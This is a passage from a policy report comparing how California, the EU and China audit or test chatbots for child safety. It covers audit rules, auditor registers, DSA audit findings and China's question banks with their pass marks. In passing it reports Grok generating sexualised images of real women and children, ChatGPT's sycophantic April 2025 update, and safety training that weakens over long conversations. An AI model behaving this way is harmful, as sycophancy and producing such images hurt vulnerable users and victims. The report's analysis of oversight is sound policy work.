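| Extra audits | None | Before every substantial modification | Only if the operator finds more risk to children |
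| Attorney General receives | Full report | Full report | Summary, or full report for cause |
| Public receives | Yearly report by the Attorney General | Full report with redactions | Operator's high-level summary |
| Researchers' access | Through the Attorney General | Through the Attorney General | None |
| Revenue exemption | None | None | Under $500 million, until 2032 |

The yearly public report would have summarised each audit, listed common failings and given compliance rates across the industry. Parents could have learned how widespread a problem was, and researchers could have studied the data behind the report. But the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) of "major costs" to the Attorney General every year.

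A less obvious change is that, in the final version, the auditor decides whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices for complying with the law. In the August version, the auditor decided whether the operator had "substantially complied" with it. Under the final wording, an operator could faithfully follow a weak policy and receive a favourable report, though a careful auditor would object that the policy didn't meet the law's requirements.

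The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, argued that audits need clear standards and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge how a product affects children. It said companies in Europe had spent millions of dollars and finished one audit only to begin the next. TechNet added that outside audits would expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does.

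The point about expertise is a strong objection to an audit that tries to measure psychological harm, but the final law requires a much easier audit. An accountant can check whether a company has a crisis protocol and follows it. The complaint about unclear standards is harder to reconcile with the final law. The June version would have required the Attorney General to write standards for auditors and procedures for the audits. The final law leaves this to AB 1405, which requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Few exist for conversations between chatbots and children.

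TechNet is right that an outside audit does not guarantee better results, but neither does a company's own testing, as the April 2025 update showed.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that chatbot companies had profited from children without facing consequences, and that audits, public incident reports and lawsuits would change this. State attorneys general had also asked companies to accept outside audits that regulators could review. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted the bill to protect adults too, recommended an audit every two years instead of every year, so the longer interval was not simply a concession to industry. The loss of the full reports and of researchers' access seems more serious, because it limits what anyone outside the company can learn from an audit, however often audits take place.

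### A register of AI auditors

AB 1405 covers any audit, including a child safety audit, of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. By 1 January 2029, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors. From that day, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. It does not have to pass an exam, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must have the necessary skills and keep the evidence behind each audit for at least ten years.

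The independence rules bar auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build. A firm cannot assign anyone who had an important role in the work under audit at the company in the past 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them start looking for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

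The operator still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that produced unreliable pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation" and does not limit how many times an operator can hire the same firm.

The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The state accountancy board instead investigates licensed accountants, who can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's own rules. This system has less power than the board that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would routinely inspect audits. An operator has little reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and the public cannot see the full report. The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

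### Whether the first audits need registered auditors

Auditors must be registered from 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. An operator that finishes its audit before then can use an unregistered auditor, and may have to, because the agency has until that day to open the register.

An audit conducted on or after 1 January 2029 probably needs a registered auditor. The doubt comes from a clause that stops AB 1405 from affecting audits under any other law that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". If that means 1 January 2027, when AB 1405 takes effect, the exception does not apply, because SB 1119's audit section becomes operative on the same day, not earlier. But the plural "dates" could also refer to 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, and child safety audits would then be permanently exempt.

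The first reading makes more sense. SB 1119 drops its own rules for auditors if AB 1405 takes effect, which would be odd if AB 1405 did not cover child safety audits. The agency can adopt regulations and could use them to clarify its interpretation before 2029.

Audits finished in 2027 or 2028 also have weak independence requirements. AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors, and the version of SB 1119's audit section that applies to these audits has no such rules. Unless the register opens early, the main safeguard is SB 1119's definition, which requires an "independent third-party auditor" but does not explain what "independent" means. An operator might argue that a consultant who had helped design its safety controls was independent enough. Operators could avoid that dispute by choosing an auditor who meets AB 1405's standards.

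### Voluntary checks under SB 813

Newsom signed a third law on AI audits, SB 813, the day before Adam's Law. By 2028 the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing how to measure them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its work.

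Such an organisation could be better suited to testing a chatbot's behaviour than an ordinary compliance auditor, but no company has to hire one. Early versions of the bill would have given companies a strong incentive by offering developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits over injuries. That protection could have outlasted the certified version of the product. Legislators removed the protection, and under the final law a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

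This gives companies a modest reason to pay for better tests. An operator sued over a child's death could show the court that experts had tested its chatbot in long conversations, and the family could respond that the tests were poor or out of date. The operator could also hire the same organisation for its child safety audit and ask it to test the chatbot as well as review the paperwork. From 2029, that organisation would probably also have to be on AB 1405's register.

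### Other states

In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators behind Adam's Law called it the most comprehensive protection in the United States for children who use chatbots. Three states that passed chatbot laws in 2025 did not require outside audits. New York's law on AI companions requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders to users that they are not talking to a person. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot they might mistake for a human. Utah makes testing part of a legal defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots, so a supplier that gives up the defence can skip the tests.

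States continued to pass chatbot bills in 2026, so these three are not a complete national count. One from New York builds on the language of AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Some California advocates wanted SB 1119 to adopt parts of the New York bill. They preferred a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy or friendship with children. An outside tester could find violations of such a ban by talking to the chatbot, without access to the company's policies.

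## European Union: yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

California's legislators considered yearly audits but chose a two-year cycle. The European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online services since 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law written mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied the same rules to ChatGPT. OpenAI has not yet had to undergo an audit, so the best evidence of what one might achieve comes from platforms that have already been audited.

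### The yearly cycle

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has formally designated them. They begin four months after the Commission notifies the company:

| Step | What happens | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses the risks its service creates, every year and before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Article 34 |
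| Mitigation | It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Article 35 |
| Audit | An outside auditor checks whether it complied with the DSA | Article 37 and Delegated Regulation 2024/436 |
| Reply | Within a month, it states how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't | Article 37(6) |
| Publication | Within three months of receiving the audit report, it publishes the report, its reply and its risk assessment | Article 42(4) |
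| Enforcement | The Commission can demand data, inspect premises, order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover | Articles 67 to 74 |

The risks include illegal content, threats to elections, harm to minors, and harm to users' physical and mental well-being. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm would fit the last two. As with California's "substantial modification", the company makes the initial decision about whether a new feature is important enough to need an extra assessment.

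The company also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement with a poor record elsewhere. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. Auditors must have technical expertise and no conflicts of interest, and they cannot audit the same company indefinitely. The company must give them the data and access to premises they need. The auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high confidence but not certainty. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and either of the last two must come with specific recommendations and a timetable.

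Companies can remove confidential material from the published report. Even so, the public gets far more than the high-level summary that California will require.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

OpenAI reports EU user numbers only for ChatGPT's web search. The monthly average was 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, according to Search Engine Land. It rose to 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. When the Commission acted, 11 months after that period ended, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

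The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that previously contained only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, though PPC Land (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December 2026. The Commission will supervise the company together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

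ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). A companion app with a few million users has no audit duty under the DSA, even if its users are intensely attached to it.

ChatGPT's first audit report is probably more than a year away. The Commission designated the first platforms in April 2023, and they had to publish their first reports by 28 November 2024, 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's would appear around the end of March 2028. OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission once it is complete, but the public may not see it until 2028 either. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models in May, June and August 2026, so by 2028 the public would be reading about versions it had long since replaced.

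### Whether the duties cover the conversation

A chatbot does not fit neatly into either of the DSA's main categories, online platforms and search engines. An online platform stores information that users provide and spreads it to the public, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers, usually for one person. Under Article 3(j), a search engine must be able to search more or less the whole web for its users, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

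The platform label could have caused a different problem. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that platforms have a "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. They say it is a search engine when it consults the web, which they report it does for 46% of queries, and resembles a platform when users build their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. They also argue that it is a kind of search engine even when it doesn't consult the web, because a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need for information.

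That last argument is the weakest because Article 3(j) requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its training does not search them. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a passage in another EU law, the AI Act, that applies the DSA's search rules to chatbots, but the passage says "to the extent that" they search websites, which supports a narrower reading. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata similarly told Tech Policy Press that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

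Stan, citing Politico, writes that the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. This difference matters for safety because a 15-year-old could talk to a chatbot every night about a lost friendship without ever needing a web search. On the narrowest reading of the DSA, OpenAI would not have to assess the risk to her.

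The designation could be read to cover ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that Article 34 requires companies to assess their service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the designation refers simply to ChatGPT, without separating search from the rest. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

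The broader reading seems more practical for ChatGPT, because a conversation can move in and out of web search without the user noticing. The Commission has mentioned minors and mental well-being among the risks to assess, but it gave the same list for Reddit and Roblox, so the list doesn't establish which reading applies. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show which reading it has chosen, and the Commission can then object.

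Designation also gives outside researchers new rights under Article 40. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others can collect publicly accessible data from the service, but ChatGPT has little of it because conversations are private. The vetted route may be slow. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications for platform data, and researchers had withdrawn six, according to PPC Land.

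### What auditors found on the platforms

Nineteen services published audit reports in late 2024, and 23 did so a year later. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI audited X.

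Most services received a negative opinion overall, but auditors were satisfied with most of the individual obligations. The figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
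| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

An earlier KPMG article counted 18 of the first 19 reports (95%) as negative because it included "qualified" opinions, in which the auditor objects to only part of what it examined.

The last three rows add up to 100% because they leave out every obligation that an auditor declined to judge, many of which were among the most important. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that in the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. Both lists included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. AliExpress and Instagram also received no opinion on systemic risks.

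The auditors explained that the Commission was investigating these matters and might have evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the large firms had recommended this approach. Albert suggests that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. Holznagel also rejects lack of cooperation as an excuse, since EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

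The Commission has since found problems in some of the same areas. In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommendation system breached the DSA by drawing users into harmful "rabbit holes". On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Both companies can still contest the findings. A yearly audit is most useful if it reports such failures early, but the first auditors did not report whether either company had failed in these areas.

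### Audits that accepted the company's definitions

When auditors reached a conclusion on systemic risks, they mostly checked procedures. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors asked whether the company had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard. They rarely asked whether the company had found the right risks or whether the safeguards worked.

They also tended to accept the company's own interpretation of the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no legal opinions, and it used "management's definition" of vague terms. Facebook, for example, defined a "timely" decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. Publishing these definitions is useful because outsiders can now dispute them. But an auditor who treated ChatGPT the same way would check whether OpenAI had followed its own definition of a safe answer, not whether the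 definition was any good.

Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and did not report trying different accounts or types of content. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance about the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms. This disclaimer excludes the system that chooses what people see on a social network, and in a chatbot audit it would exclude almost everything the user reads.

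The rules permit much more. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and Holznagel argues that outside evidence can create such doubts. ChatGPT's auditor would have plenty of grounds for doubt, including OpenAI's own statement that parts of its safety training can weaken over long conversations. Under the regulation, auditors should also consider whether safeguards are effective. An auditor's mandate therefore clearly allows it to commission long test conversations with simulated users, though the regulation does not specify that kind of test.

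Different methods also make it hard to compare companies. A Tech Policy Press review of the first audits of recommendation systems likened it to "comparing apples to artichokes", because platforms and auditors had each developed their own definitions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how eight platforms let influencers label paid content. Auditors had judged all eight compliant, even though they interpreted the duty differently and some checked it much less rigorously than others.

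The auditors have a partial defence, because the duties on systemic risk were new and there were no accepted benchmarks for judging them. KPMG, which has an interest in the matter, was still calling for more guidance in 2026. But FTI went further under the same rules. It applied readability tests to X's terms of service and gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was also the only first-round auditor to give a negative opinion on systemic risks. X had not properly analysed how its recommendations and advertising affected those risks, and it told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it.

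### What companies changed afterwards

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO declined to judge the duties under investigation. In the second round, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations, but its report was still negative overall because of the number of open investigations.

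Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed theirs, so companies in general were not switching to find more lenient auditors. Still, X's case is a warning that the share of negative opinions can fall because a new auditor has declined to look for faults, not only because the company has corrected them.

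KPMG reports that other companies improved their public reports on content moderation, set up more orderly processes for assessing risk and added contact points and languages, often only partway through the year under audit. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommendation systems in the second round, down from several in the first. Companies most often failed in their duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal, with 43% of audit reports negative on this point.

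Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative opinions to having the highest share of them. The figures may exaggerate this decline, because its second auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that verdict to every obligation in the article.

These improvements are real, but they mostly concern procedures and paperwork. The audits do not show whether fewer people came to harm.

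### Grok, a chatbot inside a designated platform

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came under the DSA's strictest rules because it is built into X, which the Commission had already designated as a very large platform. Grok therefore did not need 45 million users of its own.

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photos of real women and children to undress them when X users asked. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children generated by users. According to the European Commission, the investigation it opened on 26 January 2026 is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's features, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing them. Failure to do these things would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act.

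Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three yearly risk reports. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An auditor who only matched each risk in a report to a safeguard would not have noticed that Grok was missing.

She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X therefore had to include it in its risk assessment. The same question will determine how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. If the Commission rules that a company cannot leave an integrated chatbot out of its assessment, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ordinary conversation out of its own.

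The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and the DSA sets no deadline. The Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, 19 months after opening proceedings. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in August 2027. The Temu case is also the closest precedent for a chatbot, because Temu was fined for failing to assess risks properly. The Commission has fined X once, in December 2025, but that €120 million fine was for breaches of its advertising archive and other transparency duties. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

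A process this slow can punish a company and clarify the law, but it cannot protect users during a feature's first weeks. The special risk report is supposed to provide that early protection, but it depends on the company recognising the danger and reporting it before launch. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much unless the Commission also enforces its existing rules.

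### The AI Act's duties for models

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* describes how the AI Act adds another layer of rules. The Act's testing duties for the most capable systems apply to the model, not the chatbot product. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An operator can change a chatbot's hidden instructions, memory or age settings without changing the model, and a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model normally has no duties under Article 55. If that company's instructions weakened the model's safeguards and a teenager came to harm, Article 55 would not require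 the company to report it, though the model's developer might have to if it found out.

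## China: prescribed test questions and safety assessments filed with the state

Unlike California and the EU, China specifies how many questions a tester must put to a chatbot and how many bad answers are too many. Its current standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The main figures come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both documents, so they helped set the tests for their own chatbots.

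### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

The state does not supply the questions. Each operator writes its own bank of at least 2,000, covering every language the service supports and all 31 risks on a fixed list. The standard divides the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
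| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as counselling | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The operator can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It should update the bank at least once a month, though the standard does not specify how many questions have to change.

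Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the nation's security or image, and encouraging separatism. The same group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which vendors elsewhere test for too. Self-harm has no category of its own. The closest risk, endangering someone's physical or mental health, is one of seven in the fourth group and needs only 20 questions.

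A chatbot could avoid harmful answers by refusing to answer anything, so the standard adds two tests of refusal. The operator writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The chatbot therefore has to answer questions about politics, and its answers must not count as harming the national image.

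| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The software check can use keywords or a classification model, a program trained to sort text into categories. Operators should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Keywords can catch banned phrases but are of little use against a chatbot that encourages despair in gentle language.

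### One service takes the test

Suppose a service answers 1,000 questions and the human graders find one of the 31 risks in 88 answers. The service passes that check because 91.2% of its answers are acceptable. The software flags 95 answers in its own sample of 1,000, so the service passes that check too, with 90.5%. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 96%, which is enough to pass. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it must answer, and the limit is 15. Under the standard's reference method, a service that misses one target fails the whole assessment of its output.

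Some of these figures are more binding than others. The 2024 document made the pass marks mandatory but only recommended most of the bank sizes and the monthly updates. The 2025 standard puts the 90% mark in its main text and the bank sizes, updates and refusal marks in an appendix labelled "for reference". The whole standard is formally only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates, but operators use it to prepare their filings.

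A sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly stable overall score, but a chatbot that answers 89% of such questions acceptably in the long run would still pass about one time in six. TC260 set no limit on how many samples an operator could draw, so an operator that narrowly failed could try again.

A bigger problem is that the score is averaged across all questions, which can hide failure on one topic. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum of 20 on physical and mental health, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A chatbot could fail all ten and still score 99%. Passing all ten would also be weak evidence of safety, because a chatbot that fails such questions a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of doing so.

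The harmful-content test also measures the model more than the product. It scores "original content" taken directly from the model, before any other processing, so users protected by a good filter may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests. Because the method uses separate questions, it would not detect safeguards that weaken over a conversation of several weeks.

Operators can easily train to this test, because the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and does not require a separate bank for the final assessment. Updating the questions monthly does little to prevent this when the company that trains the model also writes the new ones.

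### Filing with the regulator

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include popular general chatbots. Operators submit a safety assessment when they file such a service with the authorities.

The operator can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each requirement, the report must state whether the service conforms, does not conform, or falls outside the requirement, with evidence or an explanation. If the operator did the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The signatures make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they didn't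 know the results, but they don't make the assessment independent.

An operator can report meeting only some of the requirements, provided it explains the failures and how it plans to correct them. TC260 did not specify whether the authorities should accept such a filing. Companies that build on another developer's model had to choose one that the developer had already filed. This rule gives the authorities some control over the models inside small companion apps, though a filed model can still behave badly once an app gives it a new personality.

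The authorities can also use both documents as a reference for judging services, so officials could put their own questions to a chatbot and apply the same pass marks. Neither document requires them to.

After an important update, the operator must assess the model again in-house, and the standard's reference method includes checking for a record of each reassessment. This is stricter than California's law, which requires an extra audit only if the operator first finds more risk to children. But the Chinese standard doesn't define "important", and it doesn't require the operator to send the new results to anyone. ChatGPT's sycophantic April 2025 update might have passed such a reassessment, because sycophancy is not one of the standard's 31 risks.

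### Separate rules for companionship

China's newer rules do cover sycophancy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and four other government departments published the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They forbid operators from pandering to users so much that it induces dependence and damages users' real relationships. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, described the draft as a significant move beyond China's early focus on controlling content and toward addressing psychological harm.

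The draft covered AI that communicates like a human and engages in emotional interaction, which could have meant only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. The final text covers only services that involve "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research, unless they also involve such interaction. This scope is close to California's definition of a companion chatbot. A general assistant could be covered or not, depending on how people use it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules probably do not apply to operators based abroad.

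An operator must activate safety measures at the same time as the features they protect. It must then monitor the service, correct faults promptly and keep logs. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users to watch the time. It must also prominently warn users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. It must let users leave without trying to keep them talking, and tell them in advance if it plans to close the service.

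If a 15-year-old talked to a chatbot every night, the operator could not offer her a virtual boyfriend or sister, because the Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for all minors. Once it recognised her age, the operator would have to switch her to a special mode for minors. If the chatbot detected extreme distress, it would have to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly indicated that she was about to harm herself, the operator would have to intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. In California, the operator could instead connect her directly to a crisis line. If she only hinted that she saw no point in going on, this might not meet the Chinese test of clear danger.

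### What triggers an assessment

An operator must assess the safety of its service and send the report to the CAC's office in its province when:

- it launches a human-like interaction service or adds such features to an existing one;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest;
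- the CAC or another department specifies some other circumstance.

Provincial or national officials can also demand an assessment at any time. The final version keeps both user thresholds from the December 2025 draft, which Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists the same five triggers in the final version. Launching a service is enough to require an assessment, so small operators are not exempt. The user thresholds add a second check as a service grows, and they are much lower than the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users.

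The report must cover the operator's safety measures, training data, emergency procedures, complaints and corrections of serious problems. It must also give the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, information that transcripts alone would not show.

However, the Measures set no pass mark and do not mention simulated users or any other specific test. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who is also listed as a drafter of both testing standards, considers this lack of numbers the hardest part of the new rules. She told Feng (2026), in *Changes in Human-Like Interaction Services*, that no quantified standard exists for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in.

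More detailed standards may follow. In Guo's *New Rules on Human-Like AI Interaction Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the institute that helped draft the earlier standards, calls for supporting rules and wants operators to use official "sandboxes", controlled environments for testing new services. In *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), Dong and Wang propose compulsory risk tests in advance and say operators should consider users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection. Tests with simulated users could supply some of the missing measurements, but a pass mark for emotional dependence would be much harder to justify than one for banned content.

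The provincial office must review existing assessment reports on paper every year and verify the facts. If an operator has not carried out a required assessment, the office must order one, and it can inspect the operator's premises when it considers this necessary. Operators don't have to repeat the assessment every year, so a service that changes little could go a long time without a new one unless officials ask for it.

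### Small fines and large withdrawals

The authorities can summon an operator's senior managers, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the operator refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the operator between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. These amounts apply where no other law sets a penalty. They are small for a large company, and California's maximum for one intentional violation affecting two children is about the same.

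The threat of closure matters far more. App stores must also check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, and act against apps that break the rules, removing them if necessary. An operator that ignored the regulator could therefore lose its main route to new users.

Enforcement began before the rules took effect. In April and May 2026, according to Feng, reporters tested several companion apps and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap and that some characters made sexual remarks. The internet regulator in a district of Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for corrections, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended service in May to make changes. An analyst quoted by Feng said that a Shanghai campaign removed 14,000 AI characters and other "agents".

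On 20 July the CAC announced a national campaign against content that included suggestive or vulgar output from AI characters. In the days after the rules took effect, reporters had found sexualised characters in one app, including one portrayed as a 16-year-old girl. The app had added identity checks, so an inspector who looked only for the required controls might have recorded an improvement and missed what the characters were saying.

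The largest companies withdrew features instead of adapting them. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their user-created agents on 15 July (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026). Tencent's Yuanbao had closed a similar feature on 30 June. In Song and Wen's *New Rules on Human-Like AI Take Effect* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the cost of compliance and the vagueness of the term "emotional interaction". Users had created so many agents that the companies could hardly check which ones had turned from tools into companions.

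These closures removed some risky products but also ended relationships that mattered to people. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Doubao gave users 12 days' notice and kept their data available until October. The rules require notice but set no minimum period, and they do not require operators to help users distressed by a closure. Morrin's warning about abruptly ending a conversation could apply even more strongly to shutting down a companion that someone has relied on for months.

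### Scores that outsiders cannot see

China's numerical tests have an advantage over the audits of procedures in California and Europe, because an operator that follows the standard has to measure how often its model gives a harmful answer. If the operator keeps its questions and grading consistent, it can also use this figure to see whether an update has made the model worse.

The figure is much less useful for comparing companies, because each one writes and grades its own questions. A company with easy questions could score 97% while a safer competitor with harder ones scored 92%. Officials could correct for this by giving every service the same secret sample of questions. CSET's translators doubt whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition and rapid changes to models in China.

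Outsiders cannot check the results either. The Measures require provincial offices to share assessment reports with other government departments, but not with the public. Parents cannot find out how a companion app handled suicidal users in its assessment, and researchers cannot compare its reported safeguards with its behaviour. The public learned about EchoMe's faults from reporters who had used the app.

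This secrecy is more troubling because the CAC also controls political speech online. When it orders a company to correct or close a chatbot, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the chatbot endangered its users or offended the state. The minimum bank contains 150 questions on the three plainly political risks and 20 on physical and mental health, so a company also has more reason to train its model on the political questions than on the health ones.

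Without revealing any test questions, the CAC could reduce these problems by publishing each chatbot's score for each of the 31 risks, along with the number of questions each score is based on. Parents could then look up the health score separately, and companies could no longer use a good average to hide a bad score.

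## Mental health chatbots: Utah's testing defence and medical device rules

China's rules on companionship can apply to a general assistant because of how people use it. In the United States, two sets of rules for mental health chatbots depend much more on the purpose for which a company offers its product. Utah gives companies a legal defence if they test their chatbots before release and keep testing them. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can require evidence before a product goes on sale and reports of harm afterwards.

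### How a company earns Utah's defence

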